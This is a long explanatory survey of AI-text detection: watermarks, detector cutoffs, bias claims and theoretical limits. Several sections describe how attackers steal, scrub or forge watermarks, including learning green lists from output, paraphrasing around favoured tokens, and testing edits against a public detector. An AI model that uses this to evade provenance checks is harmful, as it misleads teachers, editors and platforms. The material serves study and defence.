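Paraphrasers rarely replace all of a text's wording, so part of a watermark can survive. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and the 2023 paraphraser DIPPER rewrite watermarked texts from an open model. In the main tests, each green list depended on one preceding token. The detector's AUROC was above 0.999 before the rewriting. It fell by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for texts that started at 600 tokens. Detection stayed more accurate for the longer texts even though DIPPER shortened them to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300.

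Some of the signal survived because paraphrases reuse phrases and long words, which often consist of several tokens. The researchers tried different prompts, including one that told GPT-3.5 not to repeat any pair of consecutive words from the original, and used whichever worked best. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 might not catch most of these texts at a strict cutoff.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested human rewriting at a much stricter false positive rate of 0.001%. Volunteers reworded watermarked answers to remove the watermark and were relatively good at it, but the watermark still became detectable after 800 tokens on average. That is about 600 words, which is short for a university essay but far longer than most product reviews. For short texts like these, a platform could combine many posts from the same account.

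Mixing AI text with human writing also dilutes the watermark. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted 150 watermarked tokens into a 600-token human passage, the AUROC stayed above 0.95. They also designed a test that searches a document for the stretch with the highest z, so that the surrounding human text doesn't hide the signal. This search needs a higher cutoff than a single test because it gives an unmarked document many chances to score high by chance.

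"On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models" concludes that watermarks withstand rewriting better than DetectGPT or a searchable log of the model's outputs, particularly in longer texts. The researchers had invented the watermark they tested, so they were not neutral, and their results may not apply to today's products. Their green-list watermark raises the probability of some words, whereas Gemini's and Claude's watermarks leave the probabilities unchanged on average. Gemini's watermark, SynthID-Text, also relies on the four preceding tokens, so scattered edits should spoil more of its checks.

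Anthropic expects Claude's watermark to partly survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It adds that whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated is debatable. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but if another model did, the text is still AI-generated even though it no longer carries Claude's watermark.

### What outsiders can learn about the key

Someone who knew the green lists could remove the watermark with far fewer changes. In their original paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider 1,000 tokens that are all green, as their strict rule requires. An ideal edit turns both the changed token and the next one red, so 200 edits leave at least 600 green tokens. That still gives a z of 6.3, and bringing z below 4 would take about 220 such edits. Under the softer rule, if 65% of the 1,000 tokens are green, about 44 ideal edits are enough.

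Providers keep their keys secret, but the watermark's effects are visible in everything the model writes. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, a 2025 paper on defences, assumes that attackers know the design but not the key, and can send the model requests like any customer. This follows a long-standing principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything but the key is public.

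Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an attacker with enough of a model's output can estimate which words the watermark's key favours in a given context. The attacker can then remove the watermark more reliably by paraphrasing to avoid those words, or forge it by generating text that favours them. Both attacks cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against designs that researchers had considered safe.

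Making a watermark harder to learn can make it easier to erase. When lists depend on one preceding token, the same lists recur constantly, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that an observer could work them out from the words that are unusually rare after a given token. Lists that depend on longer contexts recur less often, but each edit then disrupts more of the detector's checks. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* instead uses a fixed division of the vocabulary, which provably withstands a certain amount of editing. Such a division should also be the easiest to learn, because every sentence the model writes is evidence about the same list.

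Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried a compromise in which a rule selects one of several tokens, and that token determines the list. Editing one of the other tokens often leaves the list unchanged. The ETH Zurich researchers demonstrated their forgery on a watermark of this type.

Outsiders can also find out whether a model has a watermark. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* reports that the lab can detect the presence of SynthID-Text, and Desyatirikov later tried to do the same with Claude. An attacker who detects a watermark this way doesn't get the key but does learn which design to study.

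### Why forgery matters

A forged watermark can make it look as if someone used AI when they didn't. Someone could submit a marked essay in a student's name, or circulate a marked version of a journalist's article to suggest that a chatbot wrote it. A forger could also write something hateful and make it appear to come from a particular company's model. Even a few known forgeries would help people who did use AI, because they could claim that someone else had planted the watermark in their text.

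Watermarks' very low false positive rates don't protect against forgery, because they measure only how often text without the watermark scores high by chance. A high score could still come from someone deliberately imitating the watermark.

*DITTO* (2025) describes forgery by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The second model learns the watermark along with the style, and can then write texts that the first model's watermark detector accepts. Blopig worried that this could happen by accident if other companies trained on Claude's output.

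Some forgeries need no second model. Adding the word "not" to a genuine 200-token response may reverse its meaning, but in the four-token design this affects only about five checks and lowers z from 4.2 to 4.1, so the detector would still attribute the altered sentence to the provider's model. A watermark that survives a student's light editing will also survive malicious editing of the same size. *DITTO* cites research from 2024 showing that common design choices meant to make watermarks robust can leave them open to simple attacks.

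A genuine watermark can also mislead. A person might have ChatGPT reword a colleague's report and present the result as proof that the colleague used AI, much as someone can plant a paraphrase in a provider's log. OpenAI's detector could not settle the matter, because a positive result would not establish who wrote the text, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.

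### Who benefits from a public detector?

A public detector would let teachers, editors and people accused of using AI check a text for themselves, but it would also show evaders when they can stop editing. At a cutoff of z = 4, the 200-token example needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged. It has 130, so losing two is enough to avoid detection. A writer who can see the verdict may find this out after a handful of changes, while one who can't has to rewrite much more of the text to feel safe. Forgers could also test their attempts on the detector and use only those it flags.

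When a detector is private, people accused because of a result can't repeat the test, and outsiders can't measure its error rate on ordinary writing. Secrecy also doesn't stop attackers who learn from the model's output instead of the detector's. *DITTO* mentions one method that, according to its developers, recovers green lists and removes the watermark without access to the detector. OpenAI gives a different reason for restricting its detector, which is the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

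Meta's TextSeal2 allows a compromise with two keys, both of which influence every choice of word. The company can keep one private for a full-strength test and publish the other, so that anyone can run a weaker test that needs more text to reach the same confidence. Someone who uses the public key to erase or forge the public part of the signal would not know how to do the same to the private part, so a mismatch could reveal the tampering. However, ordinary paraphrasing weakens both parts.

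Another approach uses digital signatures, which a provider creates with a private key and anyone can verify with a public key that can't be used to sign. Fairoze et al. embed such a signature in the model's text and aim for false results never to occur in practice. This would solve much of the forgery problem, but editing the text can destroy the signature. They accept this weakness because a later proof rules out strong robustness in general.

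### Tying the watermark to meaning

Paraphrasers replace words but try to keep the meaning, so some researchers want the watermark to depend on the meaning. In an ordinary design, changing "cold" to "chilly" produces an unrelated list for the next token. A meaning-based design converts the preceding text into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and derives the list from that. "Cold" and "chilly" would then lead to nearly the same list. If this worked perfectly in the 200-token example, only the replaced tokens would lose their checks, and changing a quarter of the tokens would leave z at 3.2 instead of 1.0.

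SynGuard adds a meaning-based watermark of this kind to SynthID-Text. According to a summary by HyperAI, it improved the F1 score by 11.1% on average when attackers edited the text without changing its meaning. The gain is useful but modest. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, so it does not measure how many texts the detector would catch at a very low false positive rate.

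Stable lists also have drawbacks. The provider must compute embeddings while the model writes, and whoever checks the text must compute them again. Passages with similar meanings share lists, so an attacker can gather more evidence about each list. Adding "not" to a sentence may barely change its embedding, so the forged sentence would keep its watermark. Human texts on the same subject would also share lists, so their scores might rise or fall together. The coin-flip calculation assumes independent checks, so developers would then need to measure the false positive rate on real writing.

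Even with perfectly stable lists, a watermark survives only in the words that the editor leaves alone. For it to survive a change from "overcast" to "grey", both words would have to be on the same list. But then the model's choice between them could carry no signal, and choices between near-synonyms are where a watermark is least likely to affect what the reader learns. The signal would have to come from larger choices, such as whether the sentence mentions the clouds or the wind. A paraphraser would usually preserve those, but a text contains far fewer of them, so the detector would need a longer text. An exam answer might contain almost no such choices, because the facts largely determine its content.

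## Why does a detector work on one kind of text and fail on another?

A detector can fail on a new kind of text because its scores no longer separate human writing from AI writing. It can also fail because its cutoff was based on another kind of text, even though its scores still rank the new texts well. A new cutoff can help only in the second case. To tell these failures apart, *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of short social media posts about disasters, tests detectors with both their published cutoffs and new ones based on 6,000 separate texts.

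### Why a cutoff doesn't transfer

Suppose a detector gives human news articles an average score of 40 and AI ones an average of 65, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A cutoff of 63.3 flags 1% of the human articles. Someone uses the same detector on business letters, whose stock phrases raise both human and AI scores by 10 points.

| Cutoff | Human news flagged | AI news caught | Human letters flagged | AI letters caught |
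|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63.3 (set on news) | 1% | 57% | 9.2% | 88% |
| 73.3 (set on letters) | 0.04% | 20% | 1% | 57% |

With the cutoff set on news articles, the detector wrongly flags 9.2% of the human letters, even though it separates AI text from human text equally well for letters and news (the AUROC is 0.96 for both). Raising the cutoff to 73.3 brings the rate back to 1%. But to find that value, an organisation needs many letters that it knows people wrote. If it uses the stricter cutoff for news too, it misses four-fifths of the AI articles.

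The same cutoff can wrongly flag far more human writing in one kind of text than in another. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) set a single cutoff for a mixture of Wikipedia passages, news stories and Amazon reviews, aiming to flag 5% of the human texts. On 50-token passages, a simple log-likelihood test, which flags text to which a language model assigns a high probability, flagged 13.2% of the human Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of the human news passages. One possible reason is that language models have learned Wikipedia's standard phrasing unusually well.

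*READER* (2026) reports a similar problem with legal texts, emails and complaints. Most of the detectors it compares were less accurate with a single cutoff than with a separate cutoff for each kind of text. The researchers chose the best cutoffs using the test texts themselves, which an ordinary user can't do. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers set the cutoffs to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts, but found a higher rate on web pages. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the articles.

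### Short texts

Many detectors average a measurement over all the tokens in a text, and an average over few tokens varies more. Janga and Zhan derive what this does to a cutoff. If the average score of human writing stays the same at every length, a cutoff set on texts of n₀ tokens has the following false positive rate on texts of n tokens:

1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the human average up to the cutoff at the original length, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For a false positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. Scores for texts a quarter as long spread twice as widely, so the same cutoff is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and the detector flags 12.2% of human texts. At half the length, it flags 5.0%.

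With a cutoff meant to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens, the detector Binoculars flagged 16.7% at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. The log-likelihood test went the other way and flagged only 1.0% of the 10-token passages. Its average score changed with length, probably because a model has little context at the start of a passage and assigns low probability to almost any word. Very short passages therefore tend to score as human on this test, even when a machine wrote them.

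Setting a separate cutoff for each length kept the false positive rate close to 5%, but short passages still contained too little evidence for reliable detection. Binoculars caught 59.1% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens. The log-likelihood test caught 36.3% and 3.7% at the same lengths, so on the shortest passages it did no better than flagging texts at random. Janga and Zhan estimate that the log-likelihood test would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. They recommend that detectors give no verdict at lengths where they catch too little AI text. If the minimum detection rate is 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualifies.

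Commercial classifiers appear to need much less text. According to the blogger Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Pangram's technical report gives a false positive rate of about 0.02% for texts of 50 to 99 words and a miss rate of about 1.5% for AI texts of that length. These are the company's own figures. The independent Chicago comparison found false positive rates of up to 2.5% on passages under 50 words.

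### Unfamiliar models and settings

In 2024, many developers advertised accuracies of 99% or more, but few had tested their detectors on shared data. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of over 6 million AI texts, built to make such claims comparable. The texts came from 11 models and covered eight genres, from news and scientific abstracts to poems and recipes. They also varied in how the models chose tokens (four ways) and in which of 11 attacks were applied, including paraphrase, look-alike letters and invisible characters. The researchers tested eight open and four closed detectors. Attacks, unfamiliar models and simple changes to the generator's settings all fooled them easily.

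A model's generation settings affect detection by changing how predictable its text is. A model that always picks the likeliest token writes very predictable text, which is easy to detect with a likelihood test. It picks unlikely words more often if it draws tokens at random or if a repetition penalty lowers the probability of words it has already used. This helps explain why Binoculars, which ranked ChatGPT's RAID texts perfectly, did worse than chance on randomly sampled text from the older model MPT.

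RAID's official test sets each detector's cutoff so that it flags 5% of the human texts in each kind of writing. Detectors that perform almost equally at this cutoff can differ much more at a stricter one. Mady and colleagues submitted several versions of their classifier to the test. At a false positive rate of 5%, two versions caught 98.8% and 99.0% of the AI texts. At 1%, they caught 87.5% and 96.6%.

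The 96.6% is well above the 74% that Binoculars achieved on unaltered RAID texts in Shill and Nandi's tests, so detectors have improved a lot on this benchmark. But Mady and colleagues trained their classifier partly on RAID's own training texts, and nearly all the AI writing in their training data came from models current in 2023. Setting RAID's separate cutoffs also requires human texts of the right kind. With one fixed cutoff on two other benchmarks, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 93.1%, which means that the average of its false positive rate and the share of AI texts it missed was about 7%.

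A detector can do even better when the test contains nothing new. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 contest with 73,193 texts, consisting of New York Times articles and counterparts by six models, including GPT-4o. The winning team separated human from AI text with a perfect F1 score of 1.0000, and five of the 11 teams scored above 0.99. Naming the model that wrote a text was harder, with a best score of 0.953 and only three teams above 0.8.

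The test articles came from the same newspaper and the same six models as the training articles. The results show that classifiers can learn these differences almost perfectly, but not that they would recognise a seventh model or another newspaper's style. The choice of cutoff also made a large difference in the contest. The organisers supplied a simple method that has GPT-3.5 reword a text and measures how much the text changes, on the theory that a model alters machine writing less than human writing. It scored 0.84 or 0.85 with two of the cutoffs they tried and 0.53 with a third.

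A detector can sometimes catch text from a model it wasn't trained on. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of texts in Kazakh, trained a classifier on the output of three models and tested it on a fourth. Whichever model was left out, the classifier caught at least 94.4% of its texts at a cutoff meant to flag 1% of human ones, though results at such a strict cutoff varied between training runs. The models it had trouble detecting were those built specifically for Kazakh. This fits the evidence that large companies' models write in similar ways, so a detector trained on some of them can recognise others, while a local model may write differently.

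### Formulaic writing

The best commercial detectors make few errors on most kinds of ordinary prose. In the Chicago comparison, Pangram flagged at most 0.8% of the human texts in any genre. There are no comparable figures for code. A short function may have so few sensible versions that style-based detectors and watermark detectors both have little to measure.

Detectors are more likely to mistake human writing for AI text when it is formulaic, because it follows patterns that a model can also predict. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites one study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, and another that found false positive rates of around 8% for some types of medical informatics journal.

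*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the August 2026 study of 642 published abstracts, shows how hard such errors can be to identify. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The table gives these rates by field, along with the rates for the same recent abstracts after Gemini refined them, with Pangram's figure first in each cell.

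| Field | Published abstracts flagged | Refined abstracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% / 1.1% | 73.7% / 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% / 6.0% | 69.9% / 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% / 15.2% | 86.1% / 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% / 15.2% | 92.4% / 58.2% |

Wider use of AI in theology and political science is a more likely explanation for this than detectors mistaking formal humanities prose for AI writing. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts, which were presumably formal too. The explanation isn't certain, because nobody knows how the recent authors worked, and that result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 4%.

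### Text that is partly AI

Most detectors that researchers test give one score to a whole document, so human passages dilute the signal from AI ones. In the earlier example, articles that are half human and half AI would score about 52.5 on average, and the cutoff of 63.3 would catch only about 14% of them. Scoring each sentence separately avoids the dilution but brings back the problem of short texts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes a test on texts that people and a model wrote together, in which detectors did poorly when the segments were short, the author changed often, or people had edited the AI's sentences.

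A detector has the opposite problem when a model rewords a human text throughout, because the ideas are human but nearly every sentence carries the model's style. In the August 2026 study, Gemini refined the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 without seeing the rest of the paper. Pangram then flagged 64.4% of them and GPTZero 37.6%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. However, Gemini had changed more than the grammar. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that detectors also struggle to tell lightly polished human writing from fully generated text in Arabic.

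Raising Pangram's cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 did little to solve this. The share of refined recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85.1% to 79.8%, evidently because most of the scores were outside the range between the two cutoffs.

The two detectors also disagreed about many individual abstracts, even before the humanizer weakened their agreement. On the recent abstracts and their AI versions, their agreement was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across both periods, the humanizer cut the share of words with at least 10 letters from 18.4% to 13.8%. Long words go with higher scores on both detectors, so removing them may have helped hide the text, though these figures don't prove it.

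### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

The charge that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers rests largely on a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts, they ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English exam. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, or about 390 errors in 637 tests. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated. The same detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers.

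Liang and colleagues then had an AI model reword the essays, and the detectors flagged fewer of them as AI-generated. The average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, probably because learners rely on common words and simple sentences, which score as predictable on a likelihood test, and the rewording made the vocabulary more varied.

The study was small, and its detectors are now more than three years old. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its tool treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper raises a similar concern about autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

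When a study compares two groups of writers, the groups may differ in topic and purpose as well as in their command of English. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. They took 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had written and native speakers at a professional editing service had revised, and ran both versions through 13 public detectors. On documents from before 2023, the false positive rate for the unedited versions was 0.0% for Binoculars, 16.7% for a trained classifier called MAGE, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88.3% for RADAR and 100% for the log-rank test.

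Editing by a native speaker lowered MAGE's rate to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's to 31.6%. If non-native English triggered the detectors, the editing should have lowered all of these rates, so no single penalty for non-native English explains the results. The highest rates are weak evidence of bias, since a test that flags every document probably has a badly placed cutoff and might flag native writers' papers just as often. Park and colleagues had no papers by native speakers to check this. They also tested no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the company that supplied the documents.

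Pangram, a commercial detector, reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays, including those by English learners. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) that perfect results usually point to a fault in the test, such as test texts that were also in the training data. She gives no evidence that this happened here, but outsiders can't rule it out. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) says that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. The bias that Liang and colleagues measured was severe, but there is much less evidence of it in the best current detectors.

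Not all universities use the best detectors, however. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), an article from the British higher education think tank HEPI, discusses four students accused of using AI, whose cases the student complaints body for England and Wales published in July 2025. Three were international or second-language students, and the body upheld three of the four complaints at least partly. Such accusations can therefore fail on review, though four selected cases can't show how often this happens.

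### The dispute over African writers

In 2026 the argument shifted from English learners to fluent writers. Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* argues that schools in former British colonies taught generations of Africans a careful, formal English that detectors and editors may now mistake for a chatbot's. It asks institutions to examine drafts and document histories and never to punish a writer on a detector's score alone.

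If formal African English triggered detectors, they should also flag articles from before people commonly wrote with AI. The blogger Cremieux tested this with 150 articles that the Pan African Review had published before 2024. Whitcomb reports that Pangram flagged none of them, and that the share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and then much more steeply in 2025 and 2026. Pangram also flagged the article that made the complaint, but a biased detector would flag it too, so the older articles are better evidence.

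The check makes a large bias in Pangram unlikely for this publication, but it covered only one outlet and one detector. Finding no errors in 150 articles is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. The result for published commentary may not hold for African fiction or student essays. The result would also mean little if Pangram had trained on these articles as examples of human writing. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, told Cremieux that it had not, but his statement is the only evidence for this.

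The best-known case involved fiction. After The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged nearly all of Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza's winning story as AI-generated, the Caine Prize investigated for a month. According to NPR, the investigators interviewed those involved, examined drafts and timestamps, and established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours. They let the award stand. The Atlantic defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated the stories of all 25 previous winners as entirely human.

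Those 25 results are further evidence against a general bias towards flagging African fiction, but they don't help much in judging whether the detector was wrong about one particular story. An error rate is an average across many texts and writers, and a detector may wrongly flag a writer with an unusual style much more often. Drafts and timestamps are evidence about how this writer produced this story, so the prize had good reason to give them more weight than the detector's score.

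Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, calls the treatment of such writers racism. NPR notes that every author accused in the year's literary scandals was nonwhite, and asks who decides which texts to check. A detector with the same false positive rate for every group can still lead to more false accusations against one group if people check that group's work more often. At a rate of 0.1%, checking 5,000 human-written stories by one group would lead to about five false accusations, while checking 500 by another would probably lead to one or none.

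## Has anyone proved that detection must fail?

Nobody has proved that detection must fail in general. One theorem limits how well any detector can classify a text, but the limit depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing, which the theorem does not specify. Another shows that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can reliably judge a text's quality and can turn one good text into a very different one through small edits. In tests, attackers have only partly met those conditions.

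### How distance limits detection

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Here, one distribution gives the probability of each possible text when a human writes, and the other when an AI writes. The TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of texts.

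Suppose that only four texts were possible:

| Text | Probability from a human | Probability from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 40% |

Texts C and D make up 70% of AI writing and 30% of human writing. No other set of texts has a larger gap, so the total variation (TV) distance is 0.4. A detector that flags C and D has a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%.

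Any detector with a cutoff flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation distance (TV). *Who Wrote This?* expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half of the texts are AI-generated, even a detector built with perfect knowledge of both distributions would misclassify ½(1 − TV) of them, which is 30% in this example.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a limit on the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of x, the curve can be no higher than x + TV. The area under that line is 1/2 + TV. But a detection rate can't exceed 1, so the part of the line above 1 doesn't count. It forms a triangle with an area of TV²/2, which leaves

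AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, the AUROC can be at most 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it can be at most 0.595, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The best possible detector can do much worse than the bound allows. For the four texts above, the bound allows an AUROC of up to 0.82 and a detection rate of up to 41% at a false positive rate of 1%. The best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.75. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches only 4% of AI texts, by flagging text D one time in ten.

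### Does better AI writing come closer to human writing?

The bound holds for any two distributions, so it can't show that the distance between human and AI writing is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the distance shrinks as models improve, and support this with two small experiments, though they acknowledge that measuring the distance for real text is extremely difficult. In one experiment, they trained simple networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, and larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The larger versions were closer to the human text.

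This is weak evidence about current models. The networks and GPT-2 had learned only to imitate their training data, and sorting all words into five groups hides most differences in wording.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the bolder claim that convergence with human writing is the goal of training, so detection works only until models get close enough. But imitation is the goal of only the first stage of training, and later training on human ratings can make a model's style more recognisable. A model that helps people with moderate English may write better than they do, and a detector can use that difference too.

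Imitation also has to be extremely accurate before the mathematics guarantees a small distance. *Uncertainty in Authorship* relies on Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much more surprising human text is, on average, to someone who predicts it with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The inequality guarantees a TV of at most 0.1 only if D is at most 0.02 for the whole text, though the TV could be that small even with a larger D. In a text of 500 tokens, a D of 0.02 is 0.00004 per token, while a single choice between two equally likely words has a surprise of 0.69.

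Detectors' results provide a better test, because a detector's detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than the TV. In the Chicago comparison, Pangram's detection rate was always at least 97.3 percentage points above its false positive rate, so the TV for those kinds of text was probably at least about 0.97. Its results in Epoch AI's 2026 test imply a TV close to 1 when the models wrote from short prompts, and about 0.9 when they imitated a particular author. Models have become far more capable since GPT-2, but their ordinary prose is still easy to distinguish from human writing.

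Deliberate rewriting could reduce the distance, but we can't tell by how much from a detector's failure. Pangram detected 3.4% of humanized abstracts, which could mean that the distance is tiny, or that it is large and a better detector could exploit it.

A watermark increases the distance for anyone who holds the key, so the bound allows an AUROC close to 1 even if the marked text looks exactly like human writing to a reader.

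### What many texts can reveal

Small differences become easier to detect with more evidence. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made this point against the pessimistic reading of the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. In their example, an examiner with hundreds of posts from one social media account can judge them together.

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing is 0.1 for a single post. Then AI must produce some set of posts 10 percentage points more often than humans do. For example, the set might contain 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts. One post is weak evidence, but out of 1,000 posts, an AI account should have about 550 in the set and a human account about 450. The examiner can flag accounts with more than 500 posts in the set.

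A standard inequality limits how often chance pushes an account across that midpoint. For n independent posts, each kind of error has a probability of at most exp(−n·TV²/2). The distance between the two collections is therefore at least

1 − 2exp(−n·TV²/2)

With a TV of 0.1 and 1,000 posts, the formula gives about 0.99. The examiner would flag fewer than 1% of human accounts and catch more than 99% of AI ones, even though a detector judging one post at a time could catch at most 11% of AI posts at a false positive rate of 1%. With a TV of 0.05, the same result would take 4,000 posts. With a TV of 0.1 and only 100 posts, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

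*Who Wrote This?* explains why the two results are compatible. Sadasivan's bound describes what happens as the distributions get closer, while Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much evidence is needed to compensate. The bound still applies to a collection of texts, but the distance between two collections can be much larger than between two texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and Wikipedia passages. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. That gain seems too large to come from the extra evidence alone, which would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves. Pairing passages also creates many more training examples, which may explain part of the rest. In another test, paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to detect.

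A teacher with one essay can't use this method in the same way. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* notes that an examiner can keep prompting a suspected chatbot for more text, but can't get more samples of a student's submitted essay. The essay's many sentences are not independent, because they share a topic, an author and perhaps a prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to related samples and find that the number of samples needed grows as the samples become more strongly related and the related groups get larger.

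Correlation between posts can greatly reduce the evidence they provide. A thousand copies of one post provide no more evidence than one copy. Suppose an account has 1,000 posts in 50 threads of 20, and the correlation between posts in the same thread is 0.2. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 1,000 posts provide about as much evidence as 208 independent posts.

The calculation also assumes that the whole account has a single source. An account that mixes AI text with its owner's writing provides a weaker signal. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives a similar bound for AI text with a human-like share α, in which the exponent is multiplied by (1 − α)². If half of the text is human-like, an examiner needs four times as much text.

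### When more evidence makes an error worse

More texts by one person don't provide more samples of human writing in general. Suppose an honest writer has an unusual style, and 52% of their posts belong to the set that contains 45% of human posts and 55% of AI posts. With 1,000 posts, the examiner would flag this writer about 90% of the time. With 10,000, the examiner would almost certainly flag them. The extra posts measure the writer's style more precisely, but the examiner is comparing it with the wrong standard.

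*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) identifies a gap in the theory, which doesn't cover cases where human writing varies from person to person and each person's distribution is unknown. AI models are easier to characterise because a detector's maker can generate as much text from them as needed.

Detectors can do better when they only have to compare similar writing. *Who Wrote This?* describes a 2024 study of detectors built specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a postgraduate admissions test. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native English writers. The candidates had written the same kind of essay under similar conditions, so their writing probably varied less than human writing across the internet.

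A teacher can also gather a different kind of evidence by asking a student to explain an argument, then choosing the next question based on the answer. In the theorem's terms, well-chosen questions can increase the distance between a student who understands the essay and one who doesn't. But the interview tests understanding, and a student might understand an essay that a chatbot wrote or struggle under pressure to explain their own.

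### Estimating a share without judging any one text

If the aim is to find out how much of a large collection is AI-generated, there is no need to decide which texts are. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated this share for peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. The method treats the collection as a mixture, with an unknown share α of AI text:

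1. The researchers collected reviews that they knew humans had written. They also gave a language model the reviewers' instructions and the papers, and had it write its own reviews.
2. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each group. From these counts, they calculated the probability of a sentence's adjectives if a human wrote it, P(x), and if an AI did, Q(x).
3. They tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text.
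4. For the reviews under study, they found the α that made the observed sentences most probable. This is the value that maximises the sum of log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)) over all the sentences.

A simplified version with one adjective shows why this works. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 3% of AI ones, and an examiner finds it in 0.4% of new sentences. The share of AI sentences that would produce this rate is (0.4 − 0.1)/(3 − 0.1), or about 10%. But 99.6% of the new sentences don't contain the word, and the examiner could barely tell which of those an AI wrote.

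Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The estimate was 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and highest for EMNLP 2023. Sentences in the ICLR reviews had become 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant sign of AI use.

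The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and among reviewers who didn't answer the authors' replies. It was lower in reviews that cited other research. These patterns are consistent with some reviewers using ChatGPT to save time, but they don't prove it. The method's estimation error was smaller than that of methods that classify each text and count the results, by a factor of 3.4 on familiar kinds of data and 4.6 on unfamiliar ones.

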